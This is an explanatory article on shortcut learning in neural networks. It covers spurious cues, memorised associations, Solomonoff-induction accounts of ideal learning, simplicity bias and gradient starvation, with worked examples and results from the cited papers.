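# Surface features in neural networks: shortcuts, memorised associations and general-purpose learning

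## What surface features are

A neural network that labels photographs of cows correctly may have learned to recognise cows, or it may have learned to recognise the meadows they stand in. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so the two methods give the same label for nearly every picture and differ only when a cow is somewhere else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with a commercial image classifier. The classifier labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" and not "cow".

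Beery and colleagues measured how well a classifier recognises animals in new places, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those places and from nine others with a similar mix of animals. It mislabelled 19% of the pictures from familiar places and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate at new places was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and lighting and camera position also changed between places.

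In the cow example, grass is a surface feature. A surface feature is any cue, stored association or narrow rule that gives right answers on the training data without capturing what makes those answers right in general. The animal's shape is the core feature, the property that determines the right answer wherever the task comes up. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but fails where people use the model. A shortcut is a decision rule based on such a correlation.

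### Training, and two senses of "feature"

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent sets the weights by running examples through the network and computing a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats with more examples. A language model is trained this way first in pretraining, where the task is to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, and again in post-training, which turns it into an assistant.

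The loss does not depend on why an answer is right. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalise this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where standard training distinguishes features only by how well they correlate with the label. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set. Developers have limited control over which of these functions training finds.

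The word "feature" has two senses. Ilyas and colleagues use it for a property of the input, defined as any function that assigns a number to each input, such as how furry an image is. Other researchers use it for something inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with terms from philosophy, calling the property that a network represents the "content" and the internal signal that represents it the "vehicle". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the internal kind as a structure in the network's activations (the values its units take while processing an input) that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Researchers still disagree about what that structure is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space,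 and nodes of a circuit (a connected part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation).

The causal half of the 2026 definition matters for surface features because a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, might identify the animal's shape with high accuracy even when the network's answer depends on the grass.

### Cues, memories and narrow rules

People call at least three different things superficial. One is a cue in the input, like the grass. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied how language models use sentence templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, as cues. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on simple facts, and gave each type of fact (a person's birthplace, a work's genre) its own template. All the templates meant much the same, roughly "X has an established relationship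 with Y". The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual template, and 93% when antonyms replaced key words, reversing the meaning. It completed only 40% correctly in a template from another type of fact.

Their opening example is more striking but weaker as evidence. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". But the largest fine-tuned model was right on only 13% of such scrambled prompts. A model could also answer "France" because it has memorised the pair Paris and France, regardless of the template.

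A memorised association is a stored link between particular inputs and outputs that does not extend to new cases. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on earlier language models, gives an example. Shown the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked how the two names are related, a model may answer that Gates founded Microsoft. The stored fact is true, but in that sentence Gates is a visitor.

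A narrow internal rule is a separate case. Song and colleagues also report results on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 50% or more when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the most common shifts, and below 3% for every other shift. A general-purpose mechanism is one internal procedure that the network reuses across contexts and that gives right answers on unfamiliar inputs, so it would work equally well for every shift. The scores look more like the result of a few heuristics, rules that each work on part of a task's inputs. A heuristic for a shift of 13 differs from a memorised association because it decodes messages that nobody has written before. However, GPT-4's behaviour alone cannot establish which kind of mechanism it contained.

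Shaib and colleagues built a test that separates some of these cases by the pattern of successes and failures each would leave:

| What the answer depends on | Original wording | Synonyms | Antonyms or random words | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the prompt | right | right | wrong | right |
| The sentence template | right | right | right | wrong |
| A stored pair (Paris, France) | right | right | right | right |
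| A memorised prompt | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Real models fit these patterns only loosely. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick fell from 84% to 81% when synonym prompts moved to unfamiliar templates, and from 60% to 56% with random words. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign of stored pairs. On a sentiment task, the same model fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms. Shaib and colleagues could not confirm that the model had trained on either dataset, so the diagnosis is tentative.

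### Shortcuts and intended solutions

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify decision rules by which data they work on. Their toy task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Many rules fail even on the training pictures, such as "star if any pixel is white", since moons have white pixels too. Overfitting rules work on the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source. Shortcuts work on both, but unlike the intended solution, they fail under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on.

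Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated which object was shown.

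Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they held back from training. That part contains the same coincidences as the rest, so a model can score highly whether it learned a shortcut or the intended solution. Memorised associations are harder to classify. They fail on new cases, as overfitting does, but a stored link between Paris and France still gives the correct answer whenever the same question about Paris appears in a test.

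### A formal definition

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define core and spurious features by conditional independence. They split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and write $y$ for the right answer. The parts earn their names if

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

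where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". During training, in other words, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. Picture a blurred animal that could be a cow or a camel. In the training photographs, grass around it makes "cow" the better guess. If the model later works on photographs where cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass, the grass no longer helps.

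A classifier meant to tell computer code from prose might be trained on data in which all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. In this example from *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a language model fine-tuned on such data sorted new passages by language. Language appears to be the spurious feature here, and the deployment condition gives the same result, because among Spanish prose and English code, language adds nothing once it is clear whether a passage is code.

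On a strict reading of the training condition, language is not spurious, because whether a passage is code already determines every training label and language adds no information. Language would meet the condition if the training data included a few ambiguous passages, such as pseudo-code, because it would then help predict their labels. It would also count as spurious under a looser condition, which requires only that the cue predict the training labels on its own, whether or not it adds anything to the core feature. This is closer to how most researchers use "spurious", and it covers the hardest case, in which two features both predict the labels perfectly and the data give no reason to prefer either.

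### Why "surface" is relative

Which feature is core and which is a distraction depends on the task. If an office wants to send Spanish passages to one reviewer and English passages to another, language is the core feature and code is the distraction, even if the training texts are the same. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

A feature can also work without making sense to people. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label $y$ (coded as +1 or −1), so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is at least some positive number $\rho$. The feature is robust if it stays useful when an adversary can alter each input slightly in the worst possible way. Some features are useful but not robust, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn from these alone. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard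 collection with ten classes, changed each one imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures in the new training set look mislabelled.

A network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all the photographs in a class received the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what the photographs show. They do not explain every such failure. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered images that exploit these patterns from those that only exploit a flaw in one network's weights.

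Such patterns are not surface features under the conditional-independence definition as long as the model is given ordinary photographs, because they still predict the answer. They become misleading when someone tampers with the images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the further question of whether people would use these patterns in their own categories if they could see them.

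Bell and Wang object to the word "spurious" for related reasons. In statistics it means non-causal. For example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable and useful for prediction. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) relied on causality. The others called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm (28%) or was not what a human would use (18%), and some gave more than one reason.

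The reason for calling a feature spurious affects how a developer evaluates a network. One network appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a position that differed between hospitals. A developer concerned about generalisation will test the network at new hospitals, while one who wants it to reason like a physician may reject it even if it passes. Bell and Wang object that calling a feature "spurious" makes such a choice look like a fact about the data. They are right, and also right that "fails to generalise" means little until someone specifies to what, since every correlation fails on some conceivable data. The formal definition makes the choice explicit by specifying a deployment distribution, which a person still has to choose.

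In a few tasks, it is clearer whether a feature is a surface feature. Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values they compare, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order cannot affect the outcome. Yet the stretching cut one predictor's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, from 0.85 to 0.23, so that predictor had clearly relied on information irrelevant to the outcome.

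### Older parallels

The best-known precedent is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small, involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst never managed the converse test of making Hans give wrong answers by acting out the cues himself. With neural networks, researchers can run both kinds of test, by removing a cue or by planting it where it points to the wrong answer.

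Psychologists who study expertise distinguish surface similarity from structural similarity. Two physics problems can both involve a ramp and a block but require different laws to solve. Education researchers use a related term, surface learning, for rote study, which Geirhos and colleagues note prepares students well for multiple-choice exams but badly for essay questions.

### Kinds of evidence

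Theorists can work out how an ideal learner, a predictor that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours short ones, would treat a cue. They can also explain simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn easily computed features before harder ones. To find out which of two cues a real network prefers, researchers train it on data in which both predict the answer, then test it on examples where they predict different answers. With a finished model, they can change the wording, names or numbers in a task and check whether the answers stay correct. This tests how widely an ability applies but does not identify its mechanism. They can also compare outputs with the pretraining text to estimate how much the model could have copied or pieced together, and search the post-training data for the examples that gave rise to a behaviour. To learn whether a single general-purpose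 mechanism or a patchwork of heuristics produces the answers, researchers look inside the network. Some study the neurons and circuits behind one computation at a time, while others study whole weight matrices and representations to estimate how much of the network serves many tasks and how much holds particular memories.

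## Theory: how an ideal general-purpose learner would treat cues and exceptions

Whether a network is wrong to rely on a cue depends on what a good learner would have done with the same data. The best-known standard of good learning is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives the most weight to the shortest.

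### The prior and the error bound

Suppose that the data are a string of bits, $x$, and the task is to predict the next bit. The method needs a reference machine, $U$, which is a computer that can run any program. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, write the prior probability of $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

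where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts for 1,024 times as much. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the learner divides $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$. Programs that contradict the data have dropped out of both sums, so the result is a weighted average of what the remaining programs output next.

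Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a theorem by which the same learner is also a weighted mixture of predictors that output probabilities. This form shows why the method works. The usual measure of error is log loss: a predictor that gave probability $q$ to what actually happened loses $-\log_2 q$ bits. A mixture that gives predictor $i$ the weight $w_i$ must assign the data at least $w_i$ times the probability that predictor $i$ assigned, because that product is one of the terms in its sum. Taking logarithms gives

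$$\text{loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{loss of predictor } i + \log_2 (1/w_i).$$

If the learner gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, the learner's total loss will exceed that program's by at most $\ell$ bits, however much data there is.

This bound holds for every possible sequence. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, points out that some common proofs that the method is optimal are circular, because they assume that a short program generated the data. If a computable random process did generate the data, another theorem limits the expected sum of squared errors over an infinite sequence to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process, plus a constant. For a 200-bit program, the first term is about 69.

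### Why nobody can run it

Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure identifies them all, so nobody can complete the sum. Sterkenburg also gives an argument, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable substitute can have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor then incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step. A universal learner would soon predict the sequence well, because a fairly short program generates it (the predictor plus an instruction to choose bits this way).

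Running more programs for longer produces estimates of $M(x)$ that approach it from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall as they grow. A longer computation may therefore give a worse prediction.

### A rule against no pattern

The bound gives a rough estimate of when an ideal learner would switch from one explanation to another. Take addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 112, so that 60 + 60 gives 7. A learner that sees no pattern treats all 113 answers as equally likely and loses $\log_2 113$, or about 6.8 bits, on each sum. A learner that uses the rule for addition loses nothing, but suppose the rule takes 200 more bits to write. It saves about 198 bits over 29 examples and 205 over 30, so it becomes the better explanation at the thirtieth example. After 40 examples, the odds in its favour are about $2^{73}$ to 1.

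Storing the answers one at a time has no such advantage, because each answer takes 6.8 bits to store and saves only 6.8 bits if its sum appears once. A table of all 12,769 sums would take about 87,000 bits. The small networks in the "grokking" experiments memorised thousands of these sums long before they could solve new ones. By this standard, they were far slower to learn the rule than they needed to be, given the data.

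When a rule has an exception, the ideal learner keeps the rule and stores the exception with it. Suppose that one sum in the data always has the same wrong answer. The pure rule gives that answer a probability of zero, so a single occurrence eliminates the pure rule. A program that combines the rule with one stored exception is still consistent with the data. It is about 20 bits longer, because it takes 13.6 bits to specify which of the 12,769 sums is exceptional and 6.8 to give its answer. The extra length delays the crossover only from 30 examples to 33.

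### A cue against a rule

Suppose that the answers are yes or no and that a cue is right 95% of the time. The best program based on the cue gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer the cue indicates. This program loses 0.07 bits when the cue is right and 4.3 bits when it is wrong. Over 1,000 examples, 950 with the cue right and 50 with it wrong, the program loses about 286 bits. An exact rule loses nothing, so the ideal learner drops the cue for the rule only if the rule is less than 286 bits longer than the cue program.

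A learner gains little by memorising the cue's failures. Listing which 50 of the 1,000 examples break the pattern takes about 282 bits, almost as many as the errors themselves take.

The more reliable the cue, the more data it takes to displace it. For an exact rule that is 1,000 bits longer than the cue, the figures are:

| How often the cue is right | Bits lost per example by relying on it | Examples before the rule takes over |
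|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.286 | about 3,500 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 12,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 88,000 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

### What counts as a departure from the ideal

Relying on a cue therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned poorly. An ideal learner uses the cue until its accumulated errors outweigh the added complexity of the better rule. Even after adopting that rule, it still uses the cue when the core feature is unclear, as in a blurred image of an animal that could be a cow or a camel.

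An ideal learner also memorises facts that no short program can generate, such as people's dates of birth. Specifying a date within a known century takes about 15 bits. If a text repeats the date ten times, a learner that stores it at the first mention saves about 135 bits on the other nine.

An ideal learner also cannot separate two cues that never disagree. If all the code it sees is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, the weights of the rules "Spanish" and "code" stay in the ratio that the prior gave them. If the test for Spanish is ten bits shorter, the learner favours it by 1,024 to 1, however many examples it has seen. A single correctly labelled piece of English code would eliminate the language rule. But the learner must still be updating to make this correction, so a network whose parameters stay fixed after training is not guaranteed to make it.

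A learner departs from the ideal when it still relies on a cue after the data justify a better rule, meaning that the rule would already have saved more bits than it takes to write. To demonstrate this, a researcher needs training data in which the cue sometimes fails. The network that told stars from moons by their position had no such data, and an ideal learner might have used position too. Its failure on rearranged pictures shows that it favoured a different rule from the researchers', but not that it learned badly from what it saw.

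### The case that deep learning approximates the ideal

Some researchers think that gradient descent comes close to this ideal, although nobody designed it to. *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues at length for the hypothesis that training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a solution made of small steps that each take only a few inputs.

Part of the evidence is that researchers found recognisable algorithms in the few networks they have taken apart. There is also a mathematical argument. An arbitrary function of a million pixels would need an impossibly large network, so the functions networks learn must have some special structure. The essay proposes that this is the step-by-step structure found in programs, since a network can represent any small logic circuit without being vastly larger than the circuit. The essay also cites an experiment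 by Zhang and colleagues (2017), who trained the same network on photographs with correct labels and on photographs with random ones. It fitted both sets but generalised only from the first. On the program-search view, this is because a short program exists for the real labels, while random labels can only be fitted with a lookup table. Networks with different designs also often develop similar internal representations, as they would if they were all converging on the same few good programs.

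The hypothesis needs a reason why a search through weights would favour short programs. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an edited online discussion, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry consider one based on counting. Among programs exactly 1,000 bits long, a function that needs only 200 bits leaves the other 800 free, so $2^{800}$ of the $2^{1000}$ programs implement it. That is a share of $2^{-200}$, the same weight that Solomonoff's prior gives to a 200-bit program. Lucius suggests that simple functions similarly fill exponentially more of the space of a neural network's possible weights, because they leave many weights free to vary. If a neuron never fires, for instance, its outgoing weights make no difference.

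Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, found some direct support for this. They repeatedly gave a network random weights and checked which yes-or-no function it computed. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit in its description, as measured by a standard compression algorithm.

### Does the argument hold?

Wan and Mei offer a proof that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior, $M(x)$. They describe any text $x$ as the output of a program with four parts: the model's weights, a compressed code for the text, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for continuing it. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the compressed code, so lower training loss means a shorter program and a closer approximation to $M(x)$.

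The weak point is that Wan and Mei build the network's weights into the reference machine, so the weights don't count towards the length of the program. Counting them would add 112 billion bits for a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each. With a large enough body of text, compression might save more bits than that, but leaving the weights out removes what distinguishes a rule from a memory. A network that has stored 3,000 sums and a network that has learned to add both predict those sums perfectly, so they give the same compressed code, and under the theorem they are equally good approximations. A second theorem, about prediction, has the same gap. It shows that the constructed prior reproduces the network's own predictions, but relies on the first theorem for the claim that this prior resembles Solomonoff's.

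Wan and Mei also tested a practical idea they drew from the theory, using models from 2024. They put worked examples into the prompt for a classification task, either the ones where the model was least confident of the right answer or the ones where it was most confident. The low-confidence examples gave better accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the theory, because most accounts of learning would predict that examples a model already gets right carry little new information.

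*Deep learning as program synthesis* also gives too little evidence for its conclusion. The dissected networks prove that training can find algorithms, but the essay acknowledges that results this clean are very rare. It compares this to neuroscientists studying a game console's processor one transistor at a time and missing the program it is running. The comparison is a good reason not to count the missing evidence against the hypothesis, but it does not support the hypothesis.

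The experiment with random labels shows that what a network learns depends on its data. But the essay's example of a short program for real photographs, that cats have pointy ears and whiskers, is a pair of cues. A preference for short programs could just as well lead a network to identify cows by the grass around them. Similar representations in different networks are also ambiguous, because networks trained on the same photographs have been exposed to the same coincidences. A commenter on the essay adds that architecture and training on altered copies of the examples both affect how well networks generalise, which simplicity alone would not explain.

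The essay acknowledges two gaps. First, programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so no point on a smooth path between networks that run different programs marks where the program changes. Defining a network's program by its behaviour would not help, because a complete table of sums and an algorithm for addition give the same answers. Second, nobody has explained how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could find short programs when explicit searches for them take exponential time.

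### No prior is universal

Sterkenburg doubts that there is a single ideal to approximate. The 200 bits for the addition rule were an assumption, and the true figure depends on the reference machine. For any two universal machines, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a fixed constant, but that constant depends on the pair of machines and has no upper limit. The grass rule might take a few bits on a machine with a built-in instruction for detecting grass and thousands on another.

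If a cue and a rule disagree in the data, enough examples will outweigh a difference in their description lengths. For example, if the cue is right 95% of the time and the exact rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the learner needs about 3,500 more examples to favour the rule. If the two never disagree, no number of examples will outweigh the difference, and whether the ideal learner prefers "Spanish" or "code" depends on the machine chosen to measure description length.

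This freedom also makes it hard to say what an approximation is. Sterkenburg observes that for any computable method, one can pick a universal machine and a limit on computation under which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei do much the same when they build the weights into the machine. Any computable method also lacks the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive. Neth (2023), whom Sterkenburg cites, presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theory. They answer worries about the choice of machine by saying that all versions agree in the long run, and worries about computability by offering approximations, but the approximations need not agree in the long run.

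The preference for short programs may not be what makes the method succeed. The proof of the bound requires only that every predictor have a weight above zero. The learner would still find the addition rule if its weight were $2^{-20}$ (after 3 examples) or $2^{-2000}$ (after 294) instead of $2^{-200}$. The theorem gives no reason to expect the true rule to be short. Sterkenburg therefore interprets the result of Mingard and colleagues as the discovery of one particular preference, which may suit some data and not others.

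Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, apply the same reasoning to language models, arguing that a learner with no preferences could at best reproduce its training data. They cite an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) in which the training data fitted two rules equally well, one based on hierarchical structure and one on linear order. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, seemed to infer the hierarchical rule, as did one type of recurrent network. Convolutional networks and a simpler recurrent network learned the linear rule. Since the training data were the same, the difference must have come from the architecture.

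Chemla and Nefdt also point out that engineers have spent years keeping the architectures that do well on benchmarks and discarding the rest. So the tendencies of current models are partly the result of human selection. If a benchmark contains the same coincidences as the training data, that selection would favour models that exploit them.

### Limits on computation

The counting argument about weights assumes that training reaches solutions in proportion to the space they fill. Dmitry objects that training can only reach a solution if a path of gradual improvements leads there from the starting point. His example is parity. Suppose an input has 50 bits, and the answer is whether an odd number of five particular bits are on. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose the five, so naming them takes only about 21 bits of information, and about 30 examples would usually be enough for an ideal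 learner. With a few more examples, linear algebra finds the five bits quickly. A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* cites a result that gradient descent takes close to $n^k$ steps to find $k$ relevant bits out of $n$, which here is about 300 million steps. Lucius accepts the objection and calls his own account a simplified "toy story".

The same commenter recalls an experiment in which a network had to combine several easy image judgements by parity. It stopped learning at about four judgements, but could combine up to 20 when training also supplied the answer to each one. A network can therefore fail to learn a short rule until something in the data encourages it to learn the rule's parts separately.

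In the comments, the essay's author gives a more extreme example from cryptography. A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key to produce answers that no feasible computation can distinguish from random ones. An ideal learner would work out the key from a modest number of answers, but a practical learner could not do so without breaking the encryption that depends on such functions. The best a practical learner can do is treat the answers as random and memorise any that recur. So even when a short rule exists, memorising associations can be the best option for a learner with limited computing power.

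### Gwern's catapulting hypothesis

If what a network learns depends on which solutions training can reach, different training settings might produce less memorisation and more general rules. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) suggests a way to do this in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, but rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right. On this account, current training settles on the nearest set of weights that fits the data well, and those weights tend to encode memorised data and statistical shortcuts. The general algorithm is much further away, and training in small steps takes too long to reach it.

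Gwern would train a far larger network, perhaps with 100 trillion weights, on a small, carefully filtered dataset of about 100 million words. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. Memorisation depends on precise weights, so large steps would tend to throw the network out of solutions that rely on it, hence the term "catapulting". Simpler solutions tolerate more variation in the weights, so they would be more likely to remain. The network would retain little and score badly for most of its training.

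The support for this hypothesis is indirect, coming from grokking in tiny networks, the success of rising and falling learning rates in small models, and analogies with human forgetting. Gwern found essentially no research that had tried such learning rates on large language models. The hypothesis also has a theoretical difficulty. Storing facts does not stop an ideal learner from finding a rule, so the hypothesis requires memories and algorithms to compete for the same weights. Gwern cites one observation that suggests such competition, from Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that adding a task that a network could only memorise interfered with grokking on another task.

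The proposed test uses arithmetic, which language models of 2024 still got wrong in odd ways. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, then train models of many sizes with standard and with catapulting schedules. Gwern would compare the scaling-law exponent, which measures how steeply error on the hard problems falls as training scales up. He would not rely on average scores, because a model with many stored answers might beat one that had almost learned to add. If catapulting made the fall steeper, researchers would then look inside both kinds of model for a valid arithmetic algorithm. If the exponent did not change, catapulting might still lower the error by a constant factor, but there would be little reason to think it had moved the network from stored answers to a general method. A version that needs less compute would train a small image classifier in the same way and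 check whether it resists adversarial images, a result Gwern thinks few other theories would predict.

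## Theory: why gradient descent learns the easier cue first

The size of a feature's values barely affects an ideal learner that favours short programs, because multiplying the values by three hardly lengthens a program. Gradient descent is sensitive to size, and a model with two weights can show why.

### A worked example

Suppose that each label $y$ is +1 or −1 and each input has two features. The cue equals $3y$ in 95% of examples and $-3y$ in the other 5%. The core feature always equals $y$. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, $f$, whose sign is the predicted label. The loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$. Each step of gradient descent changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

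$$\frac{y \cdot x}{1 + e^{yf}},$$

where $x$ is the feature's value.

With both weights at zero, the denominator is 2 for every example, so the cue's weight starts to grow at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.35$ and the core feature's weight at 0.5. A feature contributes its weight times its value to the score, so the cue's contribution initially grows at a rate of 4.05 and the core feature's at 0.5. The cue's contribution grows 8.1 times as fast, even though the cue is less reliable, because its larger value increases both the gradient and the contribution to the score.

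With a learning rate of 0.1, the rest of the run goes like this:

| Steps | Cue's contribution | Core feature's contribution | Score for the right answer on an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| 230 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 13 million | 1.5 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

The exceptions are rare, but the model soon gets them confidently wrong. The denominator is then close to 1 for the exceptions and large for the other examples, so by about step 50 the 5% of exceptions pull the cue's weight down as hard as the other 95% push it up. Every example pushes the core feature's weight up, so the core feature overtakes the cue at around step 230, and the model starts to get the exceptions right. The cue's contribution settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19$, or about 1.47, while the core feature's contribution grows with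 the logarithm of training time, so the core feature needs some 13 million steps to supply nine tenths of the score.

If the cue is never wrong, longer training doesn't reduce the model's reliance on it. Every training example is then the same pair of numbers, 3 and 1, times the label, so every gradient has the same proportions and the cue supplies exactly nine tenths of the score from the first step to the last. Reversing the cue turns a score of 0.9 + 0.1 into −0.9 + 0.1, and the model gets every such example wrong. The learned weights are also the maximum-margin solution, the one that separates the two classes by the widest gap for weights of a given size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, cite proofs that gradient descent on linear networks converges to this solution whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes. If the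 cue is wrong in 5% of the examples, the maximum-margin solution gives it no weight.

### Simplicity bias

The two features in this example differ in size but are equally simple, since a single threshold on either one divides the classes. Shah and colleagues studied features that differ in simplicity, which they measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. Their simplest feature is linear, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. In a "slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in bands, so five bands need four cuts and seven bands need six. Both kinds of feature can predict the label perfectly.

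To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature's values across the test examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the slab features did not affect their accuracy, even when there were 249 of them and one linear feature. The networks could still learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was removed. On pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, image classifiers of the time relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

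Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-band slab and many noise inputs. After a few steps, the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values, and the weights on the linear feature are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

Their most surprising experiment replaced the simple linear feature with noise in 10% of examples. A classifier using that feature alone could then be right 95% of the time, while one using any of the seven-band slabs could still be right every time. The networks nevertheless relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had apparently fitted most of the exceptions individually without learning the rule that explained them. In the logistic example,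 exceptions eventually made the model use the core feature more. That did not happen here, perhaps because a large network can reduce its loss on a fixed set of exceptions by memorising them, which a model with only two weights cannot do.

These datasets are artificial, and nobody can count the straight pieces in the boundary that separates images of cows from images of camels. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, addressed the lack of a general definition of "feature" in earlier work and explained the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

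### Gradient starvation

The slower feature stays unlearned partly because an example contributes less to the logistic gradient once the cue lets the model classify it correctly with confidence. Each example's gradient has $1 + e^{yf}$ in its denominator, whichever weight is being updated. When the score is zero, an example's gradient on the core feature's weight has magnitude 0.5. Once the cue has raised the score to 3, the magnitude is 0.047, and at a score of 5 it is 0.007. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

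Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be how strongly the trained network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They proved that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and overlap in the examples they help to classify. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose weights barely move during training, which makes its output a linear function of its weights.

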